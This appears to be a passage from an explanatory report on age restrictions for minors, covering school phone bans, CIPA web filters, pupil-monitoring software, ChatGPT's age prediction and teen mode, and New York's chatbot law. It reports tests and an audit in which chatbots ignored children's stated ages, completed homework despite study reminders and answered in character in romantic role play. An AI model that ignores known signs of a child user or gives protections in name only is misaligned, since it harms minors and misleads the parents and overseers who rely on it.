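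The Florida and pouch studies measured phone use only at school. Abrahamsson did not measure phone use, but thought bans most likely left use after school unchanged. Yet some of the benefits in Norway appeared outside school. Girls who had a ban throughout middle school made two or three fewer visits to specialists for psychological symptoms, a drop of almost 60%, and 29% fewer visits to their family doctor for the same symptoms. The share of girls who needed any such care stayed the same, so the ban seems to have reduced how much treatment they needed without preventing problems from arising. Less bullying at school could explain some of that reduction, even if the girls used their phones just as much in the evening.

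Pouches had a more uneven effect on how pupils felt. Wellbeing in school surveys fell by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first year, then rose, and two years later was 0.16 above where it would have been without pouches. The fall comes mainly from schools that adopted pouches recently and the rise from those that adopted them earliest, so a single school might not see both. Few schools had usable survey data. Allcott and colleagues found no measurable change in online bullying.

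### The parents who sued New York

New York City once had a much harsher phone ban. Its schools had prohibited pagers and similar devices since 1988, and in September 2005 the discipline code barred pupils from bringing phones to school without permission. Serious enforcement began only in April 2006, when the Department of Education sent mobile metal detectors to some middle and high schools to look for weapons. They found a small number of weapons and thousands of phones, which the department confiscated. A phone ban can therefore intrude on pupils' privacy through searches at the door, but enforcing it doesn't require knowing their ages.

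A group of parents sued that July. They described children who travelled long distances by public transport and walked in the dark through dangerous neighbourhoods where few payphones worked. One parent said another pupil was stalking her daughter. The teachers' union supported the parents in court because it wanted pupils to be allowed to carry phones but not use them at school. The department replied that schools had reported 2,168 incidents involving phones in 2005–06, and described pupils using them to cheat in exams, harass people with photographs and summon friends to a fight. It rejected lockers as too expensive and "virtually impossible to implement".

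The parents lost in 2007, and on 22 April 2008 five appeal judges unanimously upheld the decision. In *Price v New York City Bd. of Educ*, Justice Mazzarelli (2008) wrote that the ban was a policy choice for the schools chancellor, which courts should not second-guess, and that it was rational in any case. A ban on having phones is easier to enforce than a ban on using them, because pupils can text without a teacher noticing. Mazzarelli pointed out that some phones still ring in theatres even though adults are asked to switch them off.

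The parents had also argued that the ban violated their constitutional right to bring up their children. The court held that it did not "directly and substantially" interfere with that right, because families could still communicate before and after school. It accepted that children would be unable to call home on the way to and from school, which was the parents' main complaint. According to Abrahamsson, Norwegian law, by contrast, does not allow schools to forbid pupils from bringing phones, because the journey is the pupils' own time. Some schools in the study reported forbidding it anyway.

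The *Price* ruling would probably protect New York's AI moratorium from a similar lawsuit. The moratorium interferes less with parents than the phone ban did, because parents don't need a classroom chatbot to find out whether their child got home. But the ruling rests on school officials' authority over their own pupils, so it offers little support to a state that wants public websites to check adults' ages.

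### Is a phone a good comparison for AI?

The court accepted a ban on possessing phones because a ban on using them was so hard to enforce. With AI, a ban on use is usually the only option. A pupil can leave a phone in a locker for seven hours, but AI is built into software that the school wants pupils to use, on a laptop they need for the same lesson.

A teacher can see a phone from across a classroom, but a laptop showing an AI-written summary looks much like one showing the assigned reading. Putting a phone in a pouch blocks access to every app on it, including future ones, without the cooperation of companies such as Apple. An AI ban has to deal with each product separately and often needs its maker's help.

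The parents in *Price* suggested phones that could only make calls, or that worked only at certain times of day, so that children could keep the useful function without the disruptive ones. The court replied that few pupils had such phones and that nobody could be sure they would all use them properly. In 2026 New York City is trying a similar approach with its reading and maths programs, and its month of confusion over which ones contained AI suggests the court's doubts were reasonable.

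Schools could do without phones fairly easily, though Florida's law lets a teacher allow them for a lesson, and Figlio and Özek note that in poorer schools a phone may be a pupil's main way to reach digital materials. Computers are much harder to give up. In 2020, during the pandemic, 38% of US teachers used digital materials for at least half of their teaching time. Allcott and colleagues suggest that phone bans may lead pupils to use video and social media sites on school laptops instead, and Saffer reports that some try this on school Chromebooks. Pupils who can't open a chatbot on a phone have the same reason to look for one on a laptop.

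It is also doubtful that restricting AI would bring the same benefits as banning phones. Phones mainly distract pupils, whereas the worry about AI is that it does their work for them. In Florida's middle and high schools, nearly half of the gain in test scores seems to have come from fewer unexcused absences, and there's no obvious reason why restricting chatbots would improve attendance. But if AI does weaken learning by doing pupils' work, removing it might raise scores more than removing a distraction does, which can't be learned from studies of phones.

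The phone studies are more useful as a guide to timing. In Florida, the clear gains in test scores came in the second year, and in schools that used phone pouches, wellbeing fell before it recovered. New York's advisory panel is due to report before the one-year moratorium ends. If an AI ban needs a similar adjustment period, the city will be judging it when its results are near their worst.

School bans on phones and on AI are most alike in that both stop applying when pupils leave school. Pupils in Goodyear's study spent 40 minutes less on their phones at school, but their total for the day was about the same. An AI ban could easily have a similar result, because pupils can use a chatbot once they get their phones back, and homework gives them a reason to. Nobody has yet measured whether pupils use chatbots this way after a school ban.

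Florida's 2023 law required pupils to put phones away during lessons. It separately required school districts to block social media on their own networks, which laptops would still use.

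## Web filters and monitoring on school computers

American schools were blocking websites long before Florida ordered them to block social media. Much of this blocking stems from the *Children's Internet Protection Act* (CIPA), which the U.S. Congress passed in 2000. CIPA requires schools and public libraries to run a filter on their computers only if they take certain federal funds, mainly the discounts on internet access called the E-rate.

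Children and adults share many of these computers, especially in libraries. CIPA treats the two groups differently but doesn't require anyone to keep a register of adults' ages. Congress also wrote into the Act that nothing in it requires tracking any identifiable user, minor or adult.

### What the filter has to block

The filter must block obscene images and child pornography for everyone. While a minor is using the computer, it must also block images "harmful to minors". These are sexual images that are patently offensive by the standard of what suits minors and have no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. CIPA counts only people under 17 as minors, so a 17-year-old pupil in Los Angeles is covered by the district's AI ban but not by the federal rule on images harmful to minors.

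CIPA requires schools to filter only pictures, so they need not block a chatbot that writes about sex to a 14-year-old. Schools may block more than the Act requires, which is how Los Angeles can use a web filter to block AI. Congress let each school board or library decide what else is inappropriate for minors and barred federal agencies from setting the criteria or reviewing the decision.

Staff may also switch the filter off. Where the E-rate applies, they may do this only while an adult is using the computer, and only for "bona fide research or other lawful purpose". Congress wrote that staff "may" do so, and whether an adult could insist on it became a central dispute when the law was challenged in court.

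### Overblocking and the Supreme Court

Any filter misses some pages it should block and also blocks some it shouldn't, which lawyers call overblocking. A group of libraries, library users and website publishers, including the American Library Association, sued over the rules for libraries. Three federal judges heard the evidence in 2002 and found that filters had wrongly blocked pages about churches, politics, health, careers, sport and travel. The filter companies that testified sorted pages by their text, so a page of sexual pictures with no words could get through. They also kept their lists of blocked sites secret, so a library didn't really know what it was blocking. The judges struck down the library rules.

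The case ended with *United States v. American Library Association, Inc.* (2003), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three, though no opinion won a majority. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, treated filtering as a library's choice about its collection, like not stocking pornography in print. He thought overblocking did little harm because an adult "need only ask a librarian" to unblock a site or turn the filter off. The government's lawyer had assured the justices that nobody would have to explain why they were asking. The trial judges had worried that some people would be too embarrassed to ask, but Rehnquist replied that the Constitution doesn't promise information at a public library "without any risk of embarrassment".

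Justice Anthony Kennedy's vote depended on the lawyer's assurance. If a librarian lifts the filter for an adult "without significant delay", he wrote, "there is little to this case". He added that adults could bring a separate challenge if some libraries couldn't do that. Justice Stephen Breyer compared asking a librarian to lift the filter with requesting a book from closed stacks or another library, which isn't anonymous either.

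Justice John Paul Stevens objected that people have little reason to ask for blocked material when they can't see what the filter hides. He compared the law to making libraries keep many of their books in unmarked, locked rooms. In 2000, 7% of public libraries filtered every terminal. Stevens accepted their choice but thought Congress could not impose it on the other 93%. Justice David Souter, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, said he would not have dissented if adults could get an unfiltered computer by asking. He thought the law did not guarantee this, because it permitted staff to lift the filter but did not require it. The trial judges had written that unblocking could take days, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the E-rate, had declined to set rules on when staff should do it.

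After the ruling, the American Library Association's *CIPA Legal FAQ* advised libraries that they had to turn the filter off for any adult who asked, without asking why. Souter's doubts proved justified in Washington State, where the North Central Regional Library refused to turn its filter off for adults. Sarah Bradburn, who was studying to become a drug and alcohol counsellor, couldn't use the library's computers to research tobacco use among young people for an assignment. According to the ACLU of Washington, the civil liberties group that brought the case, she had no internet at home and had to travel to a library in Spokane.

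The state's highest court sided with the library in 2010, again by six votes to three, as American Libraries' *Ruling* (2010) reported. Two years later a federal judge held that the library did enough by unblocking particular sites when adults asked, according to the ACLU of Washington's *A FAQ on Library Filtering Policies in Washington State* (2012). Adults in that library system therefore had to name each site they wanted unblocked to the staff, which makes Rehnquist's remark about embarrassment harder to accept.

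The 2002 findings are weak evidence of how often today's filters make mistakes, because software can now analyse pictures as well as words. Filters still make mistakes, though. The *Parents' Guide to filters and the Internet* from the Multnomah County Library in Portland, Oregon, warns that the library's filter can block material a child needs for school. Comparable evidence on school filters is scarce.

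### Three people and one blocked page

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks a page about breast cancer because of its photographs. The block affects a 15-year-old on a school laptop, a teacher on a staff laptop at the same school, and a 40-year-old on a public library computer.

When a pupil signs in with a school account, the system can log their name and grade, the address of each page and the time. If the school receives federal E-rate discounts, staff can't turn off the whole filter for a 15-year-old, but they can have a wrongly blocked site unblocked. The pupil first has to tell an adult which page they wanted. If the page is about an illness, the adult may guess that the pupil or someone in the family has it.

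A teacher's account already identifies them as staff, so nobody needs to ask their age. An authorised colleague can lift the filter, or the school can give teachers a looser one from the start. The school, which is also the teacher's employer, may still have a record of what the teacher tried to read.

What the library learns about the 40-year-old depends on the library:

- Under the Seattle Public Library's *Public Use of the Internet Policy*, anyone aged 17 or over can turn the filter off without involving staff.
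- Under the Saint Paul Public Library's *Computer and Internet Use Policy*, staff turn it off and don't ask for a reason, but they may ask to see photo ID with a birth date.
- Under the Queens Borough Public Library's *Public Internet Use Policy*, in New York City, adults can turn it off themselves if the library has their date of birth on file. Anyone else must first show proof of age.
- Under the Multnomah County Library's *Internet, filtering and blocking*, a visitor whose library record has no birth date gets filtered access only.

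CIPA does not require a register of adults' ages, but Queens and Multnomah use something close to one. They treat an unknown adult as a child, as a cautious chatbot company would. The American Library Association had suggested a lighter arrangement, in which the computer would read a library card to determine whether its holder is an adult. It would then offer the choice on screen, so the visitor would not have to speak to a librarian.

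Even in the strictest of these libraries, visitors prove their age to staff in person, and a librarian who looks at a licence doesn't need to copy it. The website with the cancer page receives no proof of age from any of the three.

### Software that reads what pupils type

A web filter mainly needs to identify the page someone requests. The FCC's guide to the law, *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, says that schools taking E-Rate discounts must also monitor what minors do online, which libraries don't have to do. Congress didn't define monitoring. A teacher walking round a computer room would seem to be enough, particularly since the Act expressly doesn't require tracking individuals. Many schools have instead bought software that tracks each pupil.

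One of the best-known products is Gaggle, which about 1,500 school districts use. Claire Bryan, a Seattle Times reporter who investigated it with the Associated Press, told the public radio station KNKX (2025) that districts install it on every pupil's device. It monitors anything the pupil types, at school or at home. Artificial intelligence picks out passages that suggest danger and alerts school staff. Fortune (2025) described one alert in Vancouver, Washington, which contained a gay teenager's online diary entry about having homophobic parents and wanting to be themselves.

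Monitoring is now normal in American schools. In one survey, 88% of teachers said their school used software to track what pupils do online, but only 45% of parents knew about it. *Hand in Hand*, a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, draws on national surveys of teachers, parents and high school pupils, and still uses the word "ubiquitous" for the technology in the heading of its chapter on monitoring.

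*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (2025) examined companies that sell online monitoring services to schools. O'Daffer and Bloss searched a database of government purchases and an index of education products, found 14 companies, and recorded what each one advertised on its website. Twelve offered to monitor pupils around the clock, in and out of school. Ten used AI to flag activity automatically, but only six reported having a team of people to review the flags. Two offered to respond to crises themselves, and their staff could decide to call the police.

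These figures come from company websites, which show what is sold rather than what each school switches on, so they may overstate how closely a typical pupil is watched. The bans on phones and AI end when pupils go home, but monitoring software on a school laptop can keep running there. Richer pupils can avoid this by using their own laptops. O'Daffer and Bloss conclude that pupils who have only a school device face more surveillance, and that bias in the software may lead it to flag pupils from marginalised groups more often.

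Schools monitor pupils' computers because they fear shootings and are trying to cope with a mental health crisis among pupils. The parents who testified to the Senate described children who confided in a chatbot while the adults around them knew little about it. The best argument for the software is that someone might notice if a pupil typed the same things on a monitored school laptop. But O'Daffer and Bloss found few studies of whether monitoring works and little openness from the companies about how their software works. A count of alerts can't show whether monitoring helps, because it doesn't measure how many of the flagged children needed help or how many pupils stopped writing honestly once they knew that the school was reading.

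A pupil who confides in a chatbot on a monitored school laptop is also sharing those messages with the school district, perhaps without knowing it. The monitoring collects far more than the birth date or selfie that the chatbot company would have requested to check the pupil's age, and the pupil doesn't have to submit anything.

### When the school's records get out

The Vancouver investigation showed that material collected by monitoring software can be exposed. When reporters filed a public records request about what kind of content Gaggle was flagging, the district inadvertently gave them access to almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted pupil documents. According to New West Record's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*, no password or firewall protected the documents, and anyone with the link could read them.

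The journalists who opened the files did not have to break in, and they reported the problem. Someone less scrupulous could have read thousands of pieces of children's private writing. The files exposed what children had written about their families and themselves, while a stolen ID document exposes a name, a face and a birth date.

Schools are not especially good at keeping data safe. In the survey that found 88% of teachers work in monitored schools, nearly one in four teachers reported a large-scale data breach at their school in the past school year. Teachers may not hear about every breach and may disagree about what counts as large. Even so, collecting less data limits what a breach can expose.

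### Who agrees for the child

Parents often have no chance to refuse. COPPA requires parental consent only for collecting personal information from children under 13. Even then, FTC guidance has long allowed schools to consent in the parent's place, provided that the company uses the information only for the school's educational purposes.

A second law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, protects pupils' education records and generally requires a parent's permission before a school discloses them. It makes an exception for a contractor that does work the school would otherwise do with its own staff, as long as the school controls how the contractor uses the records. A monitoring company can qualify, so schools have a lot of freedom to sign up for monitoring without asking each family, which may help explain why so many parents don't know about it. Hurkadli and Stewart argue in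 *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* that policy on pupils' privacy hasn't kept up with surveillance in the classroom.

The exception makes sense for ordinary school software, since a school could hardly run a timetable if every parent could veto the company that stores it. The exception is much harder to defend for software that reads a student's diary at night, because the school would not otherwise have staff do that.

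### Filtering without reading

A school can block websites without reading anything its pupils write. The simplest filter checks only the name of the site a pupil requests. Most websites now encrypt their traffic, so a filter on the school's network can detect which site a pupil visits but not what the pupil reads or types there. To see more, the school has to install software or a security certificate on the pupil's laptop so that the traffic can be decrypted.

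The school can also limit what the filter records. A weekly count of blocked sites, without names, is enough to show whether the filter is working and which sites it is blocking by mistake. Pupils can report a wrongly blocked page through an anonymous form. Teachers can do the monitoring that CIPA requires by looking at screens in the classroom. Rehnquist, responding to the suggestion that libraries should watch their users instead of filtering, wrote that close monitoring "would be far more intrusive".

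A filter that checks only the name of a site must either block or allow the whole site, so blocking one unsuitable page can also block many useful ones. A filter that examines each page can be more precise, but it has to inspect what the pupil is viewing. More privacy therefore tends to mean more overblocking, and a school has to decide how to balance the two.

Chatbots make the choice starker because checking the page means reading the conversation. A simple filter can block a chatbot entirely on school laptops, which is all the filter needs to do under New York's rule for younger pupils and the Los Angeles ban. New York's high school pilots can rely on a teacher in the room and a tool built for one task. But a school may want a general chatbot on laptops that go home, for pupils to use for algebra but not to confide in at night. A list of site names can't distinguish those uses, so a person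 or a program has to read what pupils write.

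## ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI's age prediction system analyses how people use ChatGPT, including what they talk about, to estimate which of them are under 18. The company introduced it on consumer accounts in January 2026, and since 18 August has moved flagged accounts into ChatGPT for Teens, a more restricted version of the chatbot. Because OpenAI doesn't know its users' ages, it has to analyse adults' accounts as well to find the children.

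### How an account ends up in teen mode

Anyone who creates a ChatGPT account states an age, and OpenAI doesn't check it. OpenAI puts people who say they are 13 to 17 directly into teen mode, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Age prediction is mainly for catching teenagers who claimed to be adults.

OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, lists signals used to predict a user's age, including the general topics they talk about, how and when they use the account (including the time of day), and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published at the January launch, also listed the user's stated age. The stated age counts as evidence, but other signals can outweigh it.

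Suppose the 15-year-old signs up with a birth year that makes them 19. The account starts in the adult version. If the signals later suggest that the user is a minor, OpenAI switches the account to teen mode, sends an email and shows a prompt in ChatGPT offering an age check. The account stays active. Because OpenAI updates its predictions, the switch can happen after someone has used the adult version for months. It can also happen to the 40-year-old, perhaps because the account is new and they use it late at night to help a child with algebra.

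OpenAI doesn't normally require proof of age from people who are content to stay in teen mode, so they can ignore the prompt to verify their age. A 15-year-old has good reason to ignore it, as does a 40-year-old who only wants recipes. Some users may get a separate notice that does require an age check, sometimes with a deadline.

An adult who wants the full version back must verify their age through Persona, an identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID, or both, as it may in Italy. If the user submits an ID, Persona reads the birth date and compares the photo with the selfie. Users may cover the ID number, but their name, birth date and face must be visible. Once Persona confirms that someone is 18 or over, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops running age prediction on the account.

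In January OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. According to its current help page, adults can verify their age at any time if an updated prediction moved them into teen mode, but OpenAI doesn't offer verification on every account, and a fault in its mobile apps was showing the option to people who couldn't use it.

### What Persona and OpenAI each learn

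Persona receives the most sensitive material, the user's selfie and ID, and deletes both within seven days of the check. OpenAI receives neither, but it gets a date of birth or an estimate of the user's age, presumably the birth date if the user showed an ID and the estimate if they only took a selfie. OpenAI stores this information and says it uses it only as its privacy policy describes, but the help page gives no deadline for deleting it.

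OpenAI seems to learn more from the check than it first said. When the feature rolled out in January, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported, citing OpenAI's help site, that Persona passed back only a yes or no. A yes would be enough to move the 40-year-old out of teen mode. Instead, OpenAI may learn their exact birthday, which doesn't change and which banks and doctors often use to identify people. In the arrangement that ISO and IEC describe, the provider passes on only the answer, so OpenAI would not learn the birthday.

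The seven-day limit reduces what a thief could steal from Persona, because the company should hold only the past week's selfies and IDs, though users have to trust that Persona deletes the older ones.

### What teen mode changes

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of extra instructions, filters and features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it believes belong to teenagers, rather than a separate app. These settings limit graphic violence, risky viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Since August, OpenAI's rules have also barred the model from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the model "shouldn't call itself a friend", according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*.

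Teenagers can still get homework help, in a form meant to teach. Study Mode gives hints and asks questions, and a reminder points them to it when they seem to want a finished assignment. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts about a possible crisis. OpenAI is trying to keep the homework help that Adam Raine started with while discouraging teenagers from confiding in the same product, as his father described Adam doing.

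The fullest independent test is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after it. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit romantic and sexual role play, though it still answered in character when a tester wrote "Are you cheating on me?" The homework protections were weak. In 80 runs with Study Mode off, ChatGPT showed the reminder 91% of the time but completed the assignment every time.

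Three child psychiatrists picked out 201 mental health prompts that called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to these prompts before the launch and 23% afterwards. The share of replies that encouraged the teenager to speak to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The model may have changed between the two rounds, so teen mode didn't necessarily cause either change.

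Parents got less help than the announcement suggested. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, though some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. Teenagers can also unlink a parent at any time and get round quiet hours by changing the device's time zone. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s. Testers found no difference between what a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old received. Even if OpenAI estimated every age correctly, the 15-year-old would get a version with uneven protections.

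### How often the prediction is wrong

The only widely reported error rate comes from the Wall Street Journal, which found that OpenAI's system had "at times" classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week at the time. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* repeats the 12% without "at times". The omission matters because the rate probably changes whenever OpenAI retrains the model or adjusts how cautious it is. No newer figure has replaced it. Common Sense Media complained in its review that OpenAI had published no safety data on individual features that would let outsiders check its claims.

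The 12% error rate mattered especially in early 2026 because OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would allow erotic text chats for adults and use age prediction to help keep minors out. Its advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan. OpenAI postponed it in March, and in September it still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). For now, a minor whom the system misses gets the ordinary adult version, which still restricts erotic content. If adult mode launches, the same mistake could give that minor access to erotic chats.

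TechRadar reported that ChatGPT had wrongly put more than a few adult subscribers in teen mode, and suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage topics might trigger it. One Reddit user wrote that they would cancel their subscription and delete their account if asked for a selfie. Such complaints are evidence that the error happens, but they can't establish how often, and nobody has published a rate.

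Even a low rate of mistaking adults for minors would affect many people, because ChatGPT has far more adult users than minors. Its weekly users rose from 900 million in late February, as reported by CTV News, to more than a billion by September. If 100 million of a billion users are still minors and 900 million are adults, a 12% miss rate would leave 12 million minors in the adult version. If the system also mistook 5% of adults for minors, a rate chosen only for illustration, 45 million adults would be in teen mode alongside 88 million correctly classed minors. About one in three people in teen mode would then be an adult.

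OpenAI can reduce either error by accepting more of the other. A system like this typically scores each account on how likely its owner is to be a minor, and the company restricts accounts that score above a chosen cutoff. The table shows how the two error rates change as the cutoff moves. Its figures are calculated by assuming that the scores of minors and adults form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, placed so that the middle row matches the 12% and 5% above.

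| Cutoff | Adults wrongly restricted | Minors missed | Adults' share of teen mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2% (18 million) | 22% (22 million) | 19% |
| Middle | 5% (45 million) | 12% (12 million) | 34% |
| Strict | 10% (90 million) | 6% (6 million) | 49% |

Moving from the lenient cutoff to the middle one catches 10 million more minors and restricts 27 million more adults, or nearly three adults for each minor. Moving from the middle cutoff to the strict one catches only 6 million more minors and restricts another 45 million adults, or more than seven for each minor. The exact numbers depend on the assumed curves, but the rise in adults restricted per minor caught doesn't, because the minors still missed are the ones whose habits look most like adults'.

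The calculation may overstate the number of missed minors, because teenagers who give their real age go into teen mode whatever the model predicts. If half of the 100 million gave their real age, and the 12% applied only to the rest, the system would miss 6 million. But teenagers who lie about their age may also take more care to avoid detection, which would raise the miss rate.

A good argument for a strict cutoff is that an adult who is wrongly restricted will notice and can usually fix the problem, while a 15-year-old who is missed has no reason to report the mistake. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age, which would mean a fairly strict cutoff. But adults have to submit a selfie or an ID to fix the problem. If half of the 45 million adults in the middle row verified their age over a year, Persona would process documents or faces from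 more than 22 million people. With deletion after seven days, it would hold those of about 430,000 people at any one time.

### Whether it finds a child who lies

Common Sense Media also tested whether age prediction catches teenagers who sign up as adults. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote as young adolescents, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days, during and after school hours. They mentioned starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT's replies reflected this, and one began "At 13", but OpenAI never moved any of the accounts into teen mode or asked for proof of age.

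That looks bad for the system, though it doesn't give an error rate. The testers used only a handful of accounts for a week, and some of OpenAI's signals are patterns over time that may take longer to build up. The testers were also imitating teenagers, so they may have unintentionally given off adult signals. Even so, a week is a long time for a child to go unnoticed, and stating an age of 13 made no difference. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026), who reported the test for the institute that ran it, wants OpenAI to identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving access.

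An earlier audit found the same gap between what a chatbot can work out and what its company does about it. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in 1,050 experiments between December 2025 and January 2026. The policies of all five barred children under 13, although Google allows them to use Gemini through a supervised account with a parent's consent.

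The researchers wrote prompts for children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, copying the spelling typical of each age. Some prompts disclosed the age directly, such as "i am in the 2nd grade". Others only hinted at it, by mentioning Peppa Pig or asking for help with a sum. They also wrote hints for teenagers, such as a question about making the varsity soccer team, and for adults, such as a request to rehearse a salary negotiation. After each prompt, the researchers asked the chatbot to estimate the user's age and counted the answer as correct if it fell in the right group (under 13, 13 to 17, or 18 and over). They ended every session by asking for a short poem about dogs, to check that the chatbot was still answering.

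| What the user wrote | Correct after a single prompt | Correct in a longer chat |
|---|---|---|
| A child stated their age, birthday or grade | 93% | 99% |
| A child only gave hints | 19% | 30% on average, 42% after the last hint |
| A teenager only gave hints | 78% | 87% |
| An adult only gave hints | 79% | 99% |

The chatbots did worst with children close to the age limit. From a single hint, and with help from the spelling, they correctly placed the five-year-old half the time, but they correctly placed the 11-year-old only 3% of the time. Age prediction at 18 probably has a similar problem, since a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may ask for much the same things.

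No chatbot blocked the user in any of the 720 experiments with child prompts. Only two replies suggested involving an adult, and neither mentioned parental consent. In one session, ChatGPT accepted a birth date that made the user five years old, then guessed one exchange later that the user was 16.

The researchers call this "willful ignorance". They found that chatbots were less likely to guess an age when the hints pointed to a child, yet used childish language in 27% to 33% of their replies to the child prompts, compared with at most 5% for teenagers and adults. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because a model trained on ordinary conversation may match a user's spelling and tone without inferring their age, and it may decline to guess because of a general rule against speculating about users.

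The stronger complaint is about children who stated their age. According to the audit, telling a chatbot your age should give the company actual knowledge under COPPA, just as entering a birth date at sign-up does. A company could reply that people type "I'm 13" for many reasons, such as writing a story or asking a question on a child's behalf, so restricting every such account would catch many adults. That is a reasonable argument against restricting an account after one sentence, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI did nothing when testers who had already written like middle-school pupils then repeatedly said they were 13. OpenAI could at least have prompted them to verify their age.

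The researchers also built their own version with Gemini's underlying model, instructing it to keep estimating the user's age and to end the chat once it was confident the user was under 13. It stopped 59 of 60 sessions in which a child gave their age in a single prompt. Its instructions told it not to be hasty, so after a single hint it stopped only six of 72 sessions, all with the five-year-old. When hints accumulated, it stopped every child's session before the fourth age question. Because written instructions were enough, the technical obstacle seems small, at least for children who say how old they are.

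The audit provides little evidence about OpenAI's age prediction, which works on accounts, because the researchers used all five chatbots without signing in. They needed a fresh session for every experiment and couldn't create hundreds of accounts. A child can also avoid age prediction by not signing in. Koh (2026) points out in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* that creating a ChatGPT account is optional.

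### Profiling everyone or asking some for ID

Supporters of age prediction can argue that it spares most adults from proving their age. In the middle row of the table, 855 million adults keep the full version without showing a face or a document. OpenAI already holds the conversations and the times of use, so it can estimate age from them without collecting anything new from the user. Age prediction also works for people who have no ID, unless the system misjudges their age. Checking everyone's documents would send hundreds of millions of selfies and IDs to Persona or a similar company, and even if the company kept them only briefly, it would hold a large store that thieves could target.

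Critics can answer that a person who shows an ID does so once, knowingly, while age prediction continuously analyses almost every account, including those of people who would never trigger a check. Users can see in their settings whether OpenAI treats them as under 18, but not the signals behind that classification. The signals come partly from what people discuss with ChatGPT, including illness, sex and their families. Conclusions drawn from such material may also be put to other uses. Common Sense Media notes that OpenAI can already use chats, memory and location to personalise advertising, although the company says it doesn't show ads to accounts it believes belong to minors.

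OpenAI stops predicting the age of users who verify it, so anyone who dislikes having their behaviour analysed can give Persona an image of their face or an ID instead. But the settings page doesn't show that option to accounts that OpenAI already treats as adult. Correctly identified adults may therefore have no obvious way to opt out except by emailing OpenAI to object.

Age prediction is probably the smaller intrusion for most adults, mainly because OpenAI keeps their conversations anyway. It burdens 18-year-olds most, because the system is most likely to misjudge them and they have the most trouble proving their age.

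Profiling hundreds of millions of adults to predict age is also easier to defend if it finds the children who lied about their age than if those children can write about middle school for a week without being noticed. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to treat every user as underage until verified as an adult. That would leave very few minors in the adult version, but all 900 million users would have to choose between teen mode and showing a face or an ID, as misjudged adults do now.

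Zhang Renwen, who teaches communication at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Koh that youth safety filters should be the default for everyone. Under this alternative to age prediction, adults would lose some of what they can do now, but companies would not have to estimate users' ages or ask for proof unless they let adults turn the filters off.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

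Character.AI, the service that Megan Garcia's son used, restricts teenagers more than OpenAI does. Since 2025 it has barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters, which Koh attributes to concern among parents and safety experts about unhealthy interactions. OpenAI lets teenagers use a general-purpose chatbot and tries to control how it behaves. Because of its ban, Character.AI doesn't have to rely on a model to avoid romantic exchanges with a 14-year-old or to detect a crisis in time.

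OpenAI couldn't easily copy Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for teenagers. On Character.AI, the part that worries parents is open-ended conversation with an invented character. On ChatGPT, people use the same open-ended text box for algebra, recipes and personal confessions, so removing it for teenagers would mean removing the whole product for them.

Character.AI still has to decide who is under 18, and *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* reports that it has also announced an age estimation system. Its mistakes harm users more than ChatGPT's do. A wrongly restricted adult loses the main reason to use the service, and a missed minor gets conversations that the company considers unsuitable for minors, without even the partial limits of ChatGPT's teen mode. Character.AI therefore has a stronger reason than OpenAI to check ages accurately, and its adult users have a stronger reason to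 hand over an ID when asked.

Other companies handle users' ages differently. According to Koh, Anthropic requires everyone who uses its chatbot, Claude, to have an account, analyses activity for signs that a user is under 18, and disables the accounts it identifies. Google restricts Gemini for registered users under 18 but lets people start a conversation without signing in. The companies could change these policies, unlike the legal duties in New York State's chatbot law. Koh warns that without consistent checks, young users will move to the chatbots with the fewest restrictions. A 15-year-old shut out of Character.AI can use ChatGPT or Gemini without an account, and neither OpenAI nor Google will know their age.

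## New York State's chatbot law

From 1 January 2027, a chatbot company may not offer certain features to anyone in New York State until it has checked that the person is an adult. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026. Unlike New York City's school moratorium, it also protects children at home. Adults get the same reduced chatbot until the company has established their age.

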